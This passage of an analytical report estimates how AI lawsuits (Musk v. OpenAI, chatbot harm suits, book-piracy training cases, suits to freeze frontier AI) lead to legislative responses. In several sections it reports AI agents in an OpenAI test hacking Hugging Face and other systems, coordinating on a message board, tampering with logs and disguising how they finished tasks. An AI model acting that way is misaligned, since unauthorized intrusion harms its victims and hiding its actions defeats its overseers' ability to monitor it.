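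An allegation doesn't become better supported when a second plaintiff repeats it. The quoted conversations are probably accurate, because OpenAI has the originals and could easily expose a fabrication. It is much harder to establish whether ChatGPT caused the deaths, and no court had ruled on that when California passed its law. Padilla's measures impose so little burden that weak evidence of causation is enough to justify them, but Uthmeier's fines would be harder to justify on the same evidence.

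### Pirated books

Authors have sued most of the large AI developers for copying their books to train language models, which requires enormous amounts of good prose. The developers argue that the copying is fair use, an exception in copyright law that depends partly on whether a use transforms the original and whether it replaces the original in the market. When authors filed the first suits, outsiders could guess that some of the books came from pirate websites but could not prove it.

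In January 2025, in a lawsuit brought by authors against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to let the company black out internal messages about Library Genesis, a large pirate collection, because he thought it was trying to avoid bad publicity, not protect business secrets. The messages showed that employees had worried about whether using the collection was legal, and that the team went ahead after raising the question with "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg. One engineer wrote that downloading pirated files on a company laptop "doesn't feel right". The authors' lawyers later cited emails indicating that Meta had downloaded more than 80 terabytes from pirate libraries.

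In the case against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. He ruled that training on books and scanning purchased printed books were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Two days later, Chhabria ruled for Meta on training. He said the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, and suggested that other authors might win by showing that AI-written books were flooding their market. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that thirteen authors have asked him for permission to appeal.

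Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed willfully, and a class of authors and publishers held the rights to nearly 500,000 of the books, so the theoretical maximum was more than $70 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no license for the future. Unlike Meta's settlement with the states, it sets almost no rules for how the company must behave.

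### The bills on training data

On July 16, 2025, three weeks after the two rulings, Hawley held a hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted works. He read from the Meta messages that Chhabria had unsealed, and a lawyer for the authors suing Meta testified. Five days later he and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue a company that trained AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without consent.

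This is the clearest example in AI litigation of a legislator using evidence from discovery. The documents came from company files, a judge unsealed them over the company's objection, and a senator used them days before introducing a bill on the same subject. Both judges had found that the training at issue in their cases was fair use, so authors had a reason to ask Congress for a right that copyright law might not give them. Of the cases in this history, this one comes closest to the pattern in which a plaintiff's defeat becomes the argument for a new statute.

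Other proposals came before the evidence was disclosed. In April 2024, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a House bill that would have made developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. That November, Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, proposed letting copyright owners subpoena training records. California enacted a law in September 2024 requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data, four months before the Meta messages came out. xAI is challenging the law. A district judge refused to block it, and the state has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

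Few if any bills appear to rely on Anthropic's settlement, perhaps because it dealt with downloading pirated books, which was already illegal. Authors and developers still disagree about training on lawfully obtained books, which the settlement doesn't address. The White House's March 2026 framework urged Congress to leave that question to the courts, much as Orrin Hatch preferred to let the Microsoft case run its course.

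### Outcome levels

| Lawsuits | Main evidence | How it became public | Furthest official response | Outcome level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Executives' finances, and doubts about Altman's candor | Discovery and trial | Letters to OpenAI and the SEC, and quotations in Florida's suit | 1 |
| Chatbot harm | Conversations with teenagers who died | Families' own complaints | Companion chatbot law in California | 3 |
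| Training data | Use of pirated books | Unsealed discovery documents | Senate hearing and bill | 2 |

Florida's proposed law does not raise the rating of *Musk v. OpenAI*, because Uthmeier's plan is about chatbots and crime, which he was investigating before the trial. The chatbot suits will reach level 4 if California's law survives a challenge.

Officials responded least to the case with the longest trial and most to cases that had not reached a jury. Three sets of lawsuits are too few to show that trials don't help, especially when their subjects differ so much. Legislators would surely find the deaths of two teenagers more urgent than a dispute between billionaires, no matter how the facts became public. The chatbot cases also had a remedy that a state could easily adopt by itself. To respond fully to the Musk trial, a legislature would have to decide how a charity may control a company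 worth $852 billion, and Bonta, the official best placed to act on that, had already signed an agreement.

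## Estimating the effect of future AI trials

Three groups of AI lawsuits are too few to show what the next one will lead to. The older technology cases add some evidence, and counting their results gives a starting estimate. That estimate needs adjusting, mainly because AI companies have already published much of what a trial would normally reveal.

### Seven cases, counted two ways

The table gives two outcome levels for each case. The first is the highest level that officials reached on the subject after the case began, whatever the reason. The second includes only responses that the case helped cause, according to the attribution tests. The years run from the filing of the case to the first response at the second of these levels.

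| Case | Level that followed, for any reason | Level the case helped to cause | Years | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 | 1 | 3.6 | The Senate held a hearing on the settlement |
| Google search | 2 | 1 | 3.3 | Deleted chats led to new preservation letters, but the platform bills were older |
| Google advertising | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | The Senate held a hearing on remedies, but the advertising bill was older |
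| Theranos | 3 | 0 | None | The FDA's plan for its rule was older than the scandal |
| Facebook privacy | 3 | 1 | 3 to 4 | Legislators used the Six4Three files, but California's act came from a ballot campaign |
| Social media harm | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | House members cited the settlement, but the bills' main terms were older |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | A House chairman's letter used one disclosure from the trial |

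None of the seven cases led to a federal law or a final agency rule. Only one case preceded such a change: the FDA issued its rule on laboratory tests after Holmes's conviction, but the prosecution did not cause that rule.

### The rule of succession

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time from how often it has happened so far. If k of n past cases led to a federal law or final rule, the estimated chance that the next case will is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

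The formula starts by treating every underlying rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It then averages those rates, giving more weight to the ones that fit the record better. If the true rate is p, the chance of seven failures in a row is (1 − p)⁷, so the weighted average is the integral of p(1 − p)⁷ divided by the integral of (1 − p)⁷, both from 0 to 1. That is 1/72 divided by 1/8, or 1/9.

Different ways of counting give different answers.

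| Cases counted | Successes | Cases | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, by timing alone | 1 | 7 | 22% |
| All seven, real count | 0 | 7 | 11% |
| Two Google cases merged | 0 | 6 | 12.5% |
| All seven, plus tobacco | 1 | 8 | 20% |
| Google cases merged, plus tobacco | 1 | 7 | 22% |
| All seven, plus tobacco and Prodigy | 2 | 9 | 27% |
| Only Microsoft, Theranos and Facebook | 0 | 3 | 20% |

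The last row leaves out the four cases that are too recent to judge. Both Google judgments are under appeal, the social media verdicts are less than nine months old, and the Musk verdict is less than seven months old. Congress passed the tobacco act more than ten years after the tobacco settlement, so any of the four could still change from a zero to a one. Dropping them raises the estimate from 11% to 20%, although the three remaining cases are all zeros. With so few cases, the estimate depends mostly on the formula's starting assumption of a 50% chance.

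That assumption matters even with seven cases. Another common assumption gives (k + ½)/(n + 1), or about 6% instead of 11%. Under Laplace's version, seven failures leave a 95% probability that the true rate is below 31%, so the estimate is still very uncertain.

The choice of cases is an even bigger problem. The formula requires the cases to be independent draws from one population. These seven were chosen because they are famous, and for several of them any new statute had to pass the same divided Congress. Adding tobacco and Prodigy makes the selection worse, since people remember them partly because statutes followed. A fair sample would include hundreds of technology suits little known outside the industry and would almost certainly give a lower rate. The count supports a starting range of roughly 5% to 25% for the chance that a famous case leads to a new law, with no limit on how long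 the law might take.

### Suits that ask courts to govern AI development

Several pending suits are about how companies build AI, a subject the judge largely kept out of the Musk trial. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order would also keep AI systems from directing, on their own, research into such models.

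The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. They are suing under a state unfair competition law that lets plaintiffs base a claim on violations of other laws. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of endangering people's health and interfering with their use of their property, including computers. The plaintiffs must also show that they were injured themselves, and they say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

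A judge is very unlikely to grant the freeze. Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its browser, and Bryan Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms. Halting an industry because of what its next products might do would go much further than either request. But a judge who refuses may add, as Biedscheid did, that the decision belongs to legislators, and supporters of a statute could quote that.

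A narrower suit has a better chance. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit whose lawyers also represent the four groups, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. LASST relies on California's computer-access law and seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless but acknowledges that the breach was serious.

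The subscribers in the antitrust suit *Buist v. Anthropic* have the opposite complaint from the nonprofits. On September 12, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege an illegal agreement among competitors that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and an injunction.

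Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes how the plaintiffs treat an exchange between Amodei and Sam Altman as proof that the companies knew the risk. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions, and Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. The filing contains no internal documents, and the defendants can answer that endorsing an essay is not an agreement. That answer is weaker because OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

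If *Buist* survives a motion to dismiss, discovery could reveal new information about the companies' private talks, including what they told one another about the dangers of their models. Like the Prodigy ruling, the case could also lead Congress to pass a law protecting the defendants, here by exempting safety discussions from antitrust law. The case would be only partly responsible for such a law, because Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver before anyone sued.

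### What is left for a trial to reveal

Meta's internal files hurt the company in New Mexico because they contradicted what it had told parents, whereas plaintiffs suing over catastrophic risk can rely on what the defendants have said in public. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and a Google DeepMind paper warning of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The nonprofits' lawyers add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also cite a securities filing that Anthropic had made two days earlier, in which the company warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

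The incidents are public too. The same lawyers list an attempt to hack a University of New Mexico library, a false tip to the Philadelphia police and the bypassing of a paywall on Georgia's vote counts. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Chris Painter, the president of METR, which tests AI models, described the July attack in more detail than most trials provide. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The senators learned this without testimony from Altman, who had declined an invitation to the hearing.

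A trial would probably reveal less about these subjects than the tobacco or Meta cases did about theirs. It could still show what employees told executives before an incident, how long the company waited to tell the victims, and whether its private estimates of risk were higher than its published ones. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. Only someone with legal power over the companies, such as a regulator or a plaintiff, can uncover those.

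### Whether lawsuits make companies less candid

Product liability often depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the harm, and punitive damages on whether it knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect AI companies' lawyers to push for less candor, because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves.

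Their column makes a prediction and has no data on what companies write down. The earlier cases give it some support. Google let employees' chats disappear, and some OpenAI staff reportedly avoided a channel about a deal because a court might see it. But both cases concern business conduct, and nobody has shown that an AI company cut back its safety research or testing records out of fear of lawsuits.

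Companies also have reasons not to stay silent about risks. A company that sells shares to the public can face suits from investors if it leaves out a serious risk, which is one reason Anthropic's filing was so blunt. Destroying records can also backfire, as it did for Google in the app store case. And VandeHei and Allen note that the companies will likely argue that they spoke often about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them, which they would need records to prove.

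AI agents also leave written evidence that no employee chose to create. Painter counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board. Such records are not perfectly reliable, because the agents had tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they completed their tasks. But a cautious manager who phones colleagues instead of writing to them cannot stop agents from creating these records.

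Fear of lawsuits will most likely have little effect on public warnings about AI in general but make employees more careful about recording doubts about a particular product. Discovery is best at finding those recorded doubts, so later trials may reveal less than the first ones. A legal duty to report incidents, like the one in the House's June draft, would limit this loss of information by penalizing silence.

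### Officials' response outside court

Six of the seven cases took about two to four years from the filing of the suit to produce even a hearing or a letter, and the Theranos prosecution produced neither. Officials have responded to AI incidents within weeks. Measuring the delay from when the evidence becomes public makes the comparison fairer.

| Disclosure | Where it came out | First official response | Furthest step so far |
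|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Outside court | House letter, August | Senate bill, about ten weeks after the attack |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal, which the government learned of in September 2026 | Outside court | Public criticism by the prime minister | Plans for tighter rules by November |
| Meta's messages about pirated books, January 2025 | Court order unsealing them | Senate hearing, July 2025 | Senate bill, July 2025 |
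| *Musk v. OpenAI*, April and May 2026 | Trial | House letter, 11 days after the trial opened | The same letter |

Most of the delay in court cases comes before disclosure, while the parties argue about discovery and sealing. Once evidence is out, legislators can use it quickly, whatever its source. The incidents also had an advantage unrelated to speed, because agents had attacked government systems and officials could see that this was bad without a jury verdict.

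OpenAI has published much of the evidence itself. By mid-October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister calling the breach "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct effects minor. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. The Commission was using powers it gained in August under the EU's AI Act. If a regulator already has authority, a disclosure can lead it to investigate without a new law.

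### Bills that would make AI companies easier to sue

American senators proposed widening liability in response to the attack. Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

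The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its terms. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

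Supporters have a reasonable argument that the law needs clarifying. Hacking statutes traditionally require proof of a person's intent, so when an agent breaks into a system unprompted, there is no obvious person to charge. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that claims for negligence, defective products or unfair practices might cover such cases. But he expected years of confusing rulings and preferred a statute, with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) where agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

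On October 7, Lori Trahan, who had co-written the House's June draft, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

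The White House is the main obstacle to regulation. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president spoke that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Some senators feared that strict American rules would help China, but Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which censors its internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

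### Four estimates

The estimates below are for a prominent case against an AI company that reaches trial in the next few years, including one that settles during the trial. They cover the two years after the trial ends and count only responses that the case helped to cause. The starting figures come from applying the rule of succession to the seven cases. The final figures are judgments, and someone else could defend different ones.

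| Response | Starting figure | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, inquiry or hearing | 78% (6 of 7) | 85% | 70–95% |
| State law | 11–22% (0 or 1 of 7) | 25% | 10–40% |
| Federal law or final rule | 11% (0 of 7) | 7% | 2–15% |
| Order or settlement governing the company's conduct, government plaintiff | 67% (5 of 7, any plaintiff) | 65% | 45–80% |
| The same, private plaintiff | None reliable | 15% | 5–30% |

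A single committee chair can open an inquiry. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so new chairs will be looking for subjects in January. AI is also a more popular subject than it was when most of the seven cases began. The estimated chance of an inquiry would fall to perhaps 50% if the case settled before the main witnesses testified or the judge sealed the important exhibits.

**State laws.** The starting figure depends on whether Illinois's 2024 cut in biometric damages counts, since it followed suits against many companies besides Facebook. The estimate for AI is higher because a chatbot suit has already helped to bring about a California law, and the attorneys general of New Mexico and Florida want laws related to their own cases. The chance of changing state law would be above 25% for a suit about an identifiable child and below 25% for one about future catastrophe. If New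 Mexico enacts its age verification law in 2027, the estimate should rise by several percentage points. A federal law overriding state AI statutes could reduce the estimate to almost zero on the subjects it covered.

**Federal law.** This 7% estimate is lower than the starting figure mainly because of the two-year limit, which tobacco would have missed by eight years. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and no agency has clear authority to write general rules for AI. Congress may well pass an AI law for other reasons, and the chance of that is much higher. The incidents have already given its members a motive to pass one, so a trial would mostly affect timing or details.

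A trial would most plausibly lead to a new federal law if a court held that hacking law does not apply to an agent acting without human intent. That ruling would expose an obvious gap, which the Hawley–Murphy bill is already written to fill, and would justify an estimate of about 15%. A verdict large enough to threaten a major developer would also raise the estimate, but the resulting law might favor the industry. Of the five federal statutes described earlier that owe something to lawsuits, three (Section 230, the Y2K Act and the gun makers' law) protected defendants, while the 1950 merger law and the 2009 tobacco act tightened the rules. These five are not a random sample, but they justify allowing about a one-in-three chance that any federal law a trial produced would limit liability.

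**Settlement terms and court orders.** Governments brought all five of the cases that ended with rules for the company. Private plaintiffs have done much worse. Musk lost, and the writers who sued Anthropic won $1.5 billion but almost no limits on its future conduct. California's and Florida's suits against OpenAI are therefore the most likely sources of binding terms, which could cover matters Congress has not legislated on, such as how the company tests its agents. The estimate is not higher because the companies could win and because an appeal can suspend an order for years. An early ruling that California's existing law covers what an AI agent does during testing would raise the estimate to about 80%, since OpenAI would have a strong reason to settle. If the court dismissed the suit, the estimate should fall below half, and the case for a new state law would strengthen.
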